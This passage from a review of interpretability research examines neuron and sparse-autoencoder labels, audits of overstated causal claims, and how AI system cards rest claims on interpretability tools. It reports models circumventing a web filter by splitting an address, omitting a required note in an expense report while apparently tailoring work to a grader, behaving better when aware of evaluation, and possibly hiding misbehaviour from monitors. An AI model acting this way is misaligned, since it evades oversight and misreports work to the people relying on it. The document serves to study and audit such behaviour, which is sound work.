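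Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the 90% depends on how far down the list of activations one goes. The *Titanic* neuron's weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Whether these all count as one subject or three is a matter of judgement, and if they count as one, the same leniency would make many sparse-autoencoder features look better too.

The dispute therefore depends partly on whether weak activations matter. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time a model ran, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. If features behave similarly, the feature's activations on the 880 misleading texts in the "tax fraud" example might have little effect on the model. But a small average change can include large changes on a few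 prompts, and safety evaluators are often interested in those prompts.

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents describe each neuron by running experiments on it, rather than from a list of top examples, then tested the descriptions in three ways. A model that read the description could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easier. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. Agents could also write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are much stronger evidence than a label on a web page usually has, but they come from one model.

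*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, extended the first experiment to 23 open models. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and counted the neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read that many labels for each token. The reply also found that Goodfire's figure left out a part of the model that processes every token. Including that part raised the share of active neurons the model kept from 7.8% to about 18%.

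Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoder features may have been unfair to neurons because they used the MLP block's output by default. An MLP block first computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them to produce that output. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out this choice in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. When they used the activations instead, neurons gave circuits as small as those from sparse autoencoders.

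Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons contribute to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John", both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its automated description covers only when the neuron fires and doesn't mention John. The texts that activate the neuron seem unrelated even though its effect on the output is clear, so a tool that displays only those texts would have made neurons look harder to interpret than they are.

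The results for safety work are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons were generally better than keyword searches at detecting harmful text but usually worse than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also report that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

Others doubt that the problem has gone away. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) still treat neurons with several meanings as widespread, and argue that single-pass labelling fails to capture those meanings. According to a news summary, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.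 In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the choice of texts affects how interpretable a neuron looks, and that the field's original purpose included explaining unexpected behaviour. A neuron with one clear role on ordinary web text could have a different role on prompts that cause problems.

inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. Such a study could settle more of the dispute if it scored neurons and features from the same model, on the same texts, with examples from the whole range of activations and counterexamples that are hard to tell apart from them. It would also need a version of the model with random weights, to show how much of either score comes from the text alone.

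## What papers and AI companies have claimed from these tools

A wrong label or an unstable circuit becomes a safety problem when someone bases a written claim on it. Two audits from 2026 compared the wording of interpretability papers with the evidence behind it. AI companies also make claims from these tools in system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models.

### What different evidence permits

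*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims on a three-step scale from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A claim can be about a correlation, the effect of an intervention, or what would have happened in a particular case, and each step needs stronger evidence than the one below it. The paper's example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

Suppose a model refuses half of the prompts in a test. It refuses 90% of them when a certain activation is high and 10% when it is low. In symbols, where h is the activation,

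p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal).

An analyst can now say that the activation predicts refusal, but not that it causes refusal. An earlier layer might detect violent wording, then raise the activation and separately cause the refusal.

To test whether the activation causes refusal, the analyst sets it high on every prompt and measures p(refusal | do(h := high)), where "do" means that the analyst imposed the value. If the model still refuses half of the prompts, the activation accompanies refusal but doesn't cause it. If the model refuses 80%, the activation affects refusal on the prompts tested. The analyst still can't call it "the refusal mechanism", because other parts of the model might have the same effect. The result also doesn't show that raising the activation would stop a new jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals.

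The rise from 50% to 80% also doesn't show whether the model would have refused a particular jailbreak that succeeded. The same rise could come from 30 prompts in 100 switching to refusal, or from 40 switching to refusal and 10 switching the other way. An analyst can rerun the same prompt with the activation changed, but the answer holds only for that run and depends on what the analyst keeps fixed, such as the words the model had already written.

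### Claims in 50 papers

Joshi and colleagues placed the method and wording of 186 claims, from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, on the scale and looked for wording that ranked higher than the method. One common method is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. A probe can only show correlation, so under their rules, using a probe result to claim that "the model encodes honesty" was two steps too high. Calling a patching result "the circuit" was one step too high, because "the" implies that there is only one.

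The researchers could score 185 of the claims, and 99 of those (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%) could be read as stronger than the method allowed. The wording was one step too high in 76 claims and two steps too high in 23. They chose papers to cover the main methods, not at random, so the interval doesn't account for any bias in the selection.

The language model Claude Opus 4.5 did the original coding by reading the papers, extracting the claims and assigning the steps. People defined the steps, reviewed the reasoning for five example papers and set up a check of 43 claims against the original papers. In that check, 84% of the claims needed no correction.

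Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then scored the same claims using the same written rules. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance agreement. Alpha was 0.66 for the methods, above the target of 0.6 they had set in advance, but 0.56 for the wording, below the target. All seven models agreed on whether a claim was too strong in only 48% of cases.

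The share of claims rated too strong depended heavily on the model used. It was 34% with DeepSeek V3 and 66% with Mistral Large. It also varied with the setup. Opus 4.5 produced a figure of 53.5% in the original session, where it could search for papers and people oversaw the work, but 42% when it worked from a single fixed prompt. An auditor using their software's default model could have reported that a third of the claims were too strong or that two-thirds were, depending on which model that was.

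The share also depends on the coding rules. It fell to 47% when Joshi and colleagues accepted 12 claims that were too strong only because of a conventional verb or the word "the". They also treat "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding rules put it on the top step, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. They acknowledge that researchers often use the word to mean only that a probe can read something from the activations. A reader who understands it that way would not be misled.

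They also coded "may encode" as "encodes", since a hurried reader might overlook the hedge. This rule probably had little effect, because only three of the 99 claims were annotated as containing an explicit hedge. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the result as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable. Several groups had replicated the findings of one paper that Joshi and colleagues used as an example of overly strong wording.

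Strong wording was about as common in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so lack of space doesn't seem to explain it. The share averaged 64% in papers about finding circuits and 35% in papers about applications. Software that returns one circuit might encourage people to write "the circuit", but Joshi and colleagues trace such language to neuroscience and engineering, where "the" can refer to the circuit that someone found. They did not record which software or settings the papers used, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

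### Assumptions that papers leave out

In a different paper also titled *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) looked for the assumptions behind causal claims. Suppose an analyst replaces the output of an attention head and the model's answer changes. To conclude that the model normally uses this head to produce the answer, the analyst has to assume that the replacement didn't activate a route that is usually dormant.

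Patching a direction and getting the expected change does not show that the model relies on that direction. Lin and Liu describe a 2024 experiment in which Makelov and colleagues patched a direction that appeared to carry a known feature and got the change they expected. They got the same change by patching a second direction at right angles to the first.

In May 2026, Lin and Liu reported an audit of ten papers, including the original study of the "Mary and John" circuit and the study by Bricken and colleagues that split neurons into features. One person coded the papers on four questions.

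| Question | Result for the ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim? | 2 explicitly, 8 implicitly, none with the basis for it |
| Does the paper state its assumptions? | 6 in part, 4 not at all, none in a section of its own |
| Does it run a test that could prove an assumption false? | 3 in part, 7 not at all |
| Does it treat a score, such as faithfulness, as causal support without stating the assumptions? | 5 yes, 3 in part, 2 no |

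Both papers that separated scores from assumptions were about how such scores can fail. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts illustrate a problem but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers with two human coders, and report that none had a section on assumptions. This adds very little, because the coders had only each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and type of method, and an abstract doesn't reveal whether the paper has such a section. The coders also often disagreed. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements, 19 or 26 of the papers treated a score as causal support.

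Claims about features often rest on the unstated assumption that a sparse autoencoder recovers the model's own units. Lin and Liu cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A toolkit's developers choose which autoencoders to offer, so an evaluator who is given only the smaller one might report that a model has no feature for blackmail without knowing that the larger one contains it.

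### A claim tested in several ways

The best-tested claim in Anthropic's recent system cards is about grader awareness, meaning that a model appears to take into account how its work will be scored. During training, a grader scores the model's answers, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model that tailors its answers to the grader may behave differently when they aren't being scored.

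Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, describes how researchers measured awareness of a grader in coding exercises. They used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into prose, on 50 random tokens that the model had written in each transcript. Another model checked the resulting descriptions for references to a grader. Claude then judged whether the whole transcript showed grader awareness that the model had not put into words. In most cases the awareness seemed passive, as if the model merely noted that a grader existed. In a minority, the descriptions suggested that the model was choosing actions to please the grader.

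Grader awareness was more common in exercises that Anthropic had already classed as easier to exploit. Sampling more tokens makes this method more likely to detect it. If 2% of a transcript's tokens would produce a relevant description, 50 random tokens have a 64% chance of including at least one, while 300 tokens have a 99.8% chance. Sampling more tokens also produces more false alarms. If 1% of descriptions mention a grader by mistake, a sample of 50 tokens would give a false alarm in 39% of transcripts with no grader awareness. Claude's second judgement could remove some of these errors, but Claude also received a summary of the exercise, which might have influenced its answer.

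The researchers therefore checked the result without the descriptions. They recorded activations for "The Assistant is writing code:" and for versions of the sentence that mentioned training and grading. The difference gave them a direction v, and they scored each activation h from the transcripts as

score = cos(h − h̄, v),

where h̄ is the average activation. The cosine is 1 if two directions match and 0 if they are unrelated. Scores were higher in the exercises where the descriptions had indicated more grader awareness. Within those exercises, they were higher for the transcripts that Claude had judged to be grader-aware.

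These findings were still only correlations. To test whether the grader directions affected the model's behaviour, the researchers suppressed them while it worked. The model then less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls, drew attention to its own good conduct or declared that it had followed instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. The researchers kept the suppression weak enough to have a negligible effect on output quality, and included a control direction made from two sentences about a train.

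The researchers also checked coding transcripts from use inside the company and found little grader awareness, which fits the idea that something about the training exercises causes it. But when they edited training prompts to look more like real use, the same habits became less common while measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Something else in the prompts must also have encouraged the habits.

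The evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion that there is "some causal link" between grader awareness and the model's style of presentation. The evidence is weaker for its broader conclusion that the results are no cause for concern about alignment. The researchers did not strengthen the grader directions to see whether the model would cheat more, though Anthropic says in the card that this experiment would test the concern directly. They also studied a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released.

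### Claims with fewer checks

Other claims in the cards rest mainly on the descriptions. Anthropic cautions in the June card that the descriptions can contain invented details, and that on their own they indicate what the model associates with its situation, not what it is reasoning about or acting on.

Some of the card's wording makes stronger claims. In one example, a user asked Mythos 5 to search a collection of papers exhaustively. The model made a single search, reported finding no relevant papers and stopped. Descriptions of its activations mentioned running out of tokens, although it had 2.43 million left. The card suggests that a mistaken association about the token budget partly caused the model to stop, and a caption says the model "believed" it was running out of tokens. The researchers could have tested the causal claim by suppressing that association and checking whether the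 model kept searching, but the card reports no such test.

In another example, readers can check much of the claim themselves. Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly. After a filter blocked its first attempt, it split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The descriptions called this a trick to bypass the filter, and the fragments are hard to explain otherwise. The card's summary draws on such examples when it reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that some of its actions are "transgressive", but it doesn't repeat the caution about invented details.

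Anthropic used the same procedure for two later models. A Claude-based investigator examined transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning and looked for places where the descriptions differed from the model's visible words. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes an expense audit in which the model noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to note the overlap, but its final report gave the higher total without a note. The descriptions at that point included "the grader likely won't care". The transcript shows that the note is missing, but only the descriptions suggest that the model left it out because of a grader.

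The July card also reports that descriptions mentioned "self-preservation" when Opus 5 wrote notes for its later sessions. Anthropic does not regard this as concerning in itself, and notes that the phrases were in the third person and did not express a wish to survive. This is weak reassurance, because the style of the descriptions comes partly from the autoencoder's training summaries. The style isn't completely fixed, however, since the descriptions for Mythos 5 included first-person phrases such as "I'm tired".

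Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, extends the list to ten patterns, including inventing results and knowingly breaking rules. The card calls the patterns consistent with earlier models and finds no sign of "significant misalignment concerns". The consistency offers limited reassurance, since an investigator with the same tool and similar instructions would tend to find similar things. All the activations came from an early snapshot saved partway through training, so the results might not apply to the released model.

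| Claim | Tool and disclosed settings | Further checks | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader awareness affects how Mythos 5 presents its code (Anthropic, June) | Natural language autoencoder, 50 tokens per transcript, different version of the model | Contrasting prompts, suppression, transcripts from real use, edited prompts | "some causal link" |
| A mistaken worry about tokens helped to end a search (Anthropic, June) | Natural language autoencoder, one transcript flagged by a probe | None reported for the cause | "driven in part by" |
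| Opus 5 links notes for later sessions with self-preservation (Anthropic, July) | Natural language autoencoder, early snapshot, mostly flagged transcripts | Human review | Not "a concerning behavior in itself" |
| Ten patterns in Mythos 5.1 don't indicate serious misalignment (Anthropic, September) | Natural language autoencoder, early snapshot, five-point rating of how informative the descriptions are | Human review | No "significant misalignment concerns" |

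The flagged transcripts were a sensible place to look for problems, but they can't show how common the problems are. They would also exclude cases where a model hid its intentions well enough for the other monitoring to miss them.

### OpenAI's evidence from behaviour

A company can also support a safety claim without looking inside the model. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal use of its coding agent, Codex. In the simulation, Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misaligned behaviour as another model, Sol. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools.

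This avoids the problem of interpreting activations, but the number of flags depends on the monitor. Suppose both models misbehave 100 times. If the monitor catches Sol 80 times and Astra only 40 times, because Astra is better at hiding what it does, Astra will appear twice as safe as Sol. Researchers study activations partly to find problems that such a monitor would miss.

### Conclusions that changed with the tool

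In the June study of grader awareness, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders but could not measure grader awareness with them. Anthropic suggests that its autoencoders may lack the relevant features, or that its procedure for interpreting features was inadequate. A team with only that tool might have reported finding no grader awareness. By April 2026, when Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos Preview, its researchers had several tools, including sparse autoencoders, directions for emotions and systems that turn activations into text. An outside evaluator with one public toolkit would have been less likely to notice that a method had failed.

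Sparse autoencoders had been more useful in 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes experiments in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of knowing it was being tested. Hua explains in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that Sonnet 4.5 had become more aware of evaluations during training. Features related to evaluations, including one about AI safety, had also become more active, and the researchers used them to steer the model.

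*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that suppressing this awareness raised the measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to 8%. If so, an evaluator who only tested the model's behaviour would have judged it more favourably than one who could also change its activations.

However, the 8% may not be the model's true rate. Steering can damage a model, which might then misbehave for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness, so the result depends on how strongly the researchers steered. In a separate study of steering with features, Anthropic varied the strength from −20 to 20, a range it describes as arbitrary. Strengths between −5 and 5 left the model's abilities intact for every feature tested, while stronger steering degraded them considerably. Those numbers don't apply directly to other software, which may use a different scale, but they show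 why a claim based on steering should state the strength used and what else changed.

The choice of measure can matter even with one model and one set of transcripts. For the June card, Anthropic measured Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated in three ways, using directions from contrasting prompts, descriptions from the natural language autoencoder, and follow-up questions to the model. All three indicated high rates of awareness, but they correlated only weakly across transcripts and often disagreed substantially. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may have several aspects, or that some of the measures may be noisy or flawed. A team that discarded the transcripts showing the most awareness before calculating how often the model misbehaved could discard different ones with each measure, and might then report a different rate.

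### Searching for a planted fault

In an auditing exercise, researchers train a model to have a fault and ask auditors to find it. Because the researchers already know the fault, they can check the auditors' answers. Most claims in a system card can't be checked in this way.

The natural language autoencoder's developers ran such an exercise with AI agents as the auditors, which had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the autoencoder outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the data used to train the fault into the model. Access to that data can make the task much easier because it may contain examples of the fault.

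This is good evidence that an auditor's tools can change the verdict. It tells us less about how the tool would perform on an ordinary model, because a fault researchers planted may be easier to describe than one that developed by accident. The developers were also testing their own method. They compared auditing with the tool to auditing without it, so the results can't show what would happen if every auditor had the autoencoder but some saw 50-token descriptions and others saw 300-token ones.

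### Google DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority because of disappointing results. The decision affected which questions the team would pursue. That year Neel Nanda, a researcher there, and colleagues argued that interpretability researchers should judge their methods by success on practical test tasks, chosen so that success would bring a larger goal closer. By this standard, a low reconstruction error or a good label score isn't enough.

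The argument is persuasive because these scores can look good even when a method has found nothing the model uses, as happened with the labels for random networks. A practical task gives researchers a reason to compare a sparse autoencoder with a simple probe. If the probe works better, researchers have no reason to use features just because a toolkit displays them by default.

Joshi and colleagues object that a test task can mislead like any other score. A probe might detect harmful requests in a test because they all contain violent words, then miss a polite request for help with poisoning someone. They cite research by Kantamneni and colleagues in which probes built on sparse autoencoders failed when the data changed. They attribute the failure to training data that did not determine which features should carry over to new data, and argue that researchers should improve how they constrain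 and evaluate autoencoders rather than discard them.

The two sides agree that a good label or reconstruction score is not enough, but they disagree on whether researchers need to know why a method works before relying on it. Success on realistic tasks may be enough for a monitor that a company can test every day on real traffic. But it is a weaker guarantee against rare behaviour that the tests have never included, such as sabotage by a model that waits for an unusual opportunity.

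A change of priority like Google DeepMind's can also affect what others find. If a large team stops developing a method, the team's public tools may become outdated, and people who keep using them will get worse results. The decision to stop would then look right whether or not the method could have improved. Conversely, a method that a company adopts for every system card can look like the right choice because the company's researchers will keep refining it.

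### Discarded runs and the choice of words

Teams rarely publish which settings they tried and dropped. Anthropic's account of its failed attempt with sparse autoencoders is a useful exception. Without it, readers would know that the descriptions and the contrasting prompts agreed, but not that another tool had found nothing. They still can't tell whether the researchers tried other numbers of tokens or other pairs of sentences before choosing the ones in the card.

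Outside reviewers face the same limit. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its purpose is to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting is, not to evaluate the models. A reviewer can notice that a card omits a setting, but would need access to the model or the records of earlier runs to find out whether the setting mattered.

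It's even harder to tell from a document why its writers chose a particular word. The summary of the June card described the risk from misalignment as "low" until Anthropic corrected it to "very low" sixteen days after publication, to match the assessment in the body. No interpretability tool caused that discrepancy. A phrase such as "the model believed" could come from a tool's prose output, but it could also come from a habit in the field or from a writer trying to keep a caption short.

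A claim in a card may not have influenced the overall verdict. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations, not to the ten patterns from the natural language autoencoder.

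## Changes to tools and reporting rules, and what is known of their effects

Outside reviewers could judge a safety claim better if they knew which settings its writers had tried and dropped. Researchers have proposed reporting rules that would reveal these settings, along with changes to the tools themselves. Most of the evidence for these proposals is about the tools' output, not about what people conclude from it.

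### Repeating the search

Méloux and colleagues propose searching for a circuit many times and reporting how much the results vary. They recommend drawing at least 100 new datasets from the original prompts, finding a circuit with each, and reporting the average overlap between the circuits and the variation in their error rates. They suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8, which for two circuits with 100 connections each means that they share at least 89. They describe this threshold as tentative, and the average overlap in their experiments was 0.56.

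They also want analysts to vary the strength of the intervention. One way to disrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the numbers that represent its words. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2, and an analyst who tried only one level could easily miss this.

An analyst can pass the overlap test by reporting a very large circuit. Two circuits that each contain a random 90% of a model's connections have an expected overlap of about 0.82, although neither explains anything. Using near-identical prompts would also raise the score, because each new dataset would resemble the last. Resampling can't reveal a default that affects every run in the same way. A rule that always breaks ties in list order, like the one Sheng and Fu found, would make the results look more stable. Reporting the circuit's size and the score for random circuits of that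 size would address the first problem but not the other two.

### How certified circuits work

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use repeated searches to decide what belongs in the circuit. The analyst supplies a model, a set of examples and any method for finding circuits, then chooses two settings. One is p, the probability of deleting each example. The other is τ, how consistent the searches must be about a component. The software then takes four steps:

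1. Delete each example with probability p and search for a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
3. Include a component if, after allowing for sampling error, its chance of appearing is above τ. Exclude it if its chance of being absent is above τ.
4. Mark every other component as undecided and leave it out of the circuit too.

With τ at 0.95, a component that appears in 990 searches is included, one that appears in 5 is excluded, and one that appears in 600 is undecided.

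The output is a circuit with a guarantee. If someone changed up to r examples and repeated the whole procedure, every component that was in or out would stay that way. A change can add, remove or replace an example, and the number of changes is

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down.

For images, Anani and colleagues normally use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers one change. Deleting 99% of the examples (p = 0.99) would extend it to 59 changes, but would leave each search only about ten examples from a set of 1,000. The guarantee has a confidence level of 99.9%.

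A thousand separate searches would be expensive, but the software reuses calculations, so the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as one search. The circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones, and at least as accurate:

| Test | Accuracy, ordinary circuit | Accuracy, certified circuit | Share of model, ordinary | Share of model, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
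| ImageNet-A, a harder set | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| "Mary and John" task | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| Completing a phrase with a later year | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

The accuracy gains on photographs are less impressive than they look, because each circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on pictures of that class. A circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The whole model scored 7% on ImageNet-A, and a bias towards the tested class may explain part of the circuits' 94%.

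The components that the procedure removed provide better evidence. In the circuit for digital watches, the components it kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the undecided ones responded to hands and wrists. An analyst using the ordinary circuit might have claimed that the model needs to see a wrist to recognise a watch.

The guarantee covers only changes to the examples. Two analysts using different types of ablation could get certified circuits that disagree. An analyst could also choose examples from a single template, or try many values of p and τ and report the most flattering ones. Anani and colleagues disclose that they tuned both settings for each language task, but readers of a safety report might not be told about such tuning. They also warn that people could mistake a certified explanation for a complete one.

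### Error bounds that allow checking

Analysts often look at a result after 100 tests, run more if it disappoints them, and stop when it looks good. This makes an ordinary 95% confidence interval too optimistic, because it is valid only if they chose the number of tests in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides bounds that remain valid however often the analyst checks.

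For scores between 0 and 1, a simple margin of error after n tests is

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2n),

where δ is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. To allow a check after every test, Asiaee replaces δ with 6δ ÷ (π²n²). These smaller chances add up to δ over all possible values of n. After 2,000 tests, the margin grows from 3 percentage points to 7.

A more complex method gives a smaller margin when the scores vary little. The margin shrank to about half a point in Asiaee's tests on the "Mary and John" task, which measured how much of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name returned when the researcher restored a circuit's activations. For a circuit of 13 attention heads, the complex method needed 102 tests to establish that the average recovery was at least 90%, while the simple one needed 1,875. Analysts who check their results as they go therefore need not run many tests.

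The bounds apply only to the kind of test the analyst chose. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits, then swapped internal values between images to test whether the simplified version still matched the original. One version matched in 99% of tests when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 69% when the chance was 50%. An analyst could report the first figure with narrow bounds and omit the second. Asiaee recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions (here, low and high chances of swapping).

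Asiaee's recovery score also counts anything above 100% as 100%, which would hide the kind of overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. An analyst who tests 20 circuits and reports the best one needs wider bounds. Asiaee suggests widening them by dividing δ by the number of circuits tested, but readers have to trust the analyst's count.

Méloux, Anani and Asiaee all tested their proposals on models, but none tested whether people who receive a stability score, a certified circuit or an error bound write more accurate claims.

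### Redesigned tools and their users

A toolkit could require users to make a choice before it runs, as InterpretML does for comparison data. Users would then know that the choice exists, but they may copy an answer from the documentation, as most participants did in Deng and colleagues' study of fairness toolkits. An experiment could easily compare a required choice with a default, but none of the studies of explanation tools described here did so.

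Showing several methods side by side has slightly more support. Participants in a study by Okeson and colleagues became less sure of their explanations after seeing more rankings, but they did not necessarily become more accurate.

In the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, people with interactive tools took less time and answered less accurately than the control group, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Across the experiment, people who were more sceptical or found their tool harder to use tended to answer more accurately. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason not to judge a redesign by how much users like it.

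The largest trial also had disappointing results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran randomised experiments with 3,800 people. The models behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether participants could see how they worked. Neither difference made people better at following the model's predictions when that would have helped them. According to Kaur and colleagues, showing too much of the model's workings even led people to follow it when it was wrong.

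Clearer explanations can also encourage people to read too much into them. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that participants were more likely to misinterpret true explanations of models that seemed easy to understand. A cleaner bar chart might help an analyst see which input ranks first but also make them more likely to conclude that it causes the outcome.

Developers often test whether their tools are easy to use. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes a study of GAM Changer, a tool for inspecting and editing models. Seven data scientists tried it after an eight-minute tutorial, then completed a usability survey and an interview. Such a study can find confusing parts of the interface, but it can't show that users reach better conclusions.

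Alvarez-Melis and colleagues argue that every interpretability tool should include a well-designed tutorial, even for experienced users. Their participants had trouble with starting odds, which supports the idea, but the researchers did not compare people with and without a tutorial. There is even less direct evidence that warnings help. In Loewenstein and colleagues' study of medical directives, telling people about a default did not remove its effect.

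### Mahale's filing protocol

Other proposals would restrict what people may claim without changing the tools. Mahale proposes a procedure for companies that want to use a circuit as evidence in a regulatory filing.

The company begins by listing every setting that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each. It also publishes a fixed program that turns any circuit into a claim. The program can't be a language model, because variation in the model's wording would be hard to separate from variation in the circuits. The company then runs every combination of settings and calculates the share of claims that match the most common one, π*. The evidence passes at a tolerance of α if

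π* ≥ 1 − α.

Presumably the company must also file the most common claim, although the protocol doesn't spell this out.

Suppose a company runs 200 combinations of settings. Fifty produce no claim, and 126 of the other 150 (84%) support "late layers", so the claim passes at a tolerance of 20% and fails at 10%. Only 63% of all 200 combinations supported it. A regulator could notice this lower figure because the protocol requires the company to report how often each setting failed to produce a claim. The company must also report the flip rate and break down any pooled results, for example by circuit size.

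For GPT-2 small, the most common claim had a share of 41%, so it failed even at 20%. Mahale's test needed 1,320 searches for circuits, each scored in several ways. Mahale says the final calculation takes little compute compared with those searches, but a company that would otherwise run one search has to run all of them, which could be expensive for a large commercial model.

The easiest way to cheat is to declare a narrow set of settings. All of Mahale's circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same claim, so a company that declared only settings that produce such circuits could report 100% agreement. It could also add near-duplicates of a method that supports its claim. If one of two methods supports the claim, agreement is 50%, but adding three minor variants of the supporting method raises it to 80%. A vague claim, such as "several layers contribute", would pass with almost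 any settings.

Mahale sees it as an advantage that the regulator doesn't have to decide which setting is correct. But someone still has to decide whether the list is complete, which takes much the same expertise. A standards body could publish the list in advance, but it would have to look beyond the popular software, since Mahale's list left out a defensible type of ablation that the library didn't offer. Mahale reports no trial of the protocol with companies or regulators.

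### Disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu propose that conferences add five requirements to their submission checklists. Authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the method that supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons for believing each. For each core assumption, they would run a test, show what happens if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. They would also explain how their conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

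For the original "Mary and John" circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every route to the answer and that patching doesn't activate a dormant route. A reviewer could then ask for evidence for both assumptions before publication.

The rule covers only papers that use causal words, so authors could avoid it by removing those words. "These heads are involved in choosing the name" sounds descriptive, but many readers will take it as a causal claim. Authors could also paste the same assumptions into every paper. Lin and Liu anticipate such boilerplate and want reviewers to distinguish it from serious discussion, but they have not tested whether reviewers can.

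The best available evidence on reporting rules comes from *Beyond Accuracy, SHAP, and Anchors* (Abba Omar, Nahar and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 124 students explained a medical AI system, most of them with the methods their course had taught. Each student received, at random, either a one-sentence policy or a longer version with a list of requirements. Students with the list more often disclosed the system's limitations, ways to reduce them and how to report harm, though many still left these out.

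The list did not make the explanations easier to understand. The researchers judged only 2% of the students' work clear and accessible to non-technical users, and they detected no difference between the policies, although the longer one specified an eighth-grade reading level. Thirty-one students claimed to have evidence that they had met the requirement for clear language, and the researchers agreed with two of them.

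The participants were mostly early-career developers explaining diagnoses of eye disease, and their grades depended on discussing the policy rather than complying with it. Some had also compared policies with classmates. Still, the trial was randomised, and the reporting rule changed what people wrote. If interpretability researchers respond similarly, Lin and Liu's rule would produce more sections on assumptions, but we shouldn't expect the researchers to judge well whether those sections are adequate.

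### Continuous review

Some problems appear only after publication. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results incomparable.

Lan and colleagues propose a website where researchers can post criticism, replications, failed experiments and partial results at any time. Users would debate guidelines there and revise them as evidence accumulates. Software would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If someone disproved an assumption, the site would mark the claims that depend on it as doubtful and alert people who follow those claims. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews and receive credit for small corrections.

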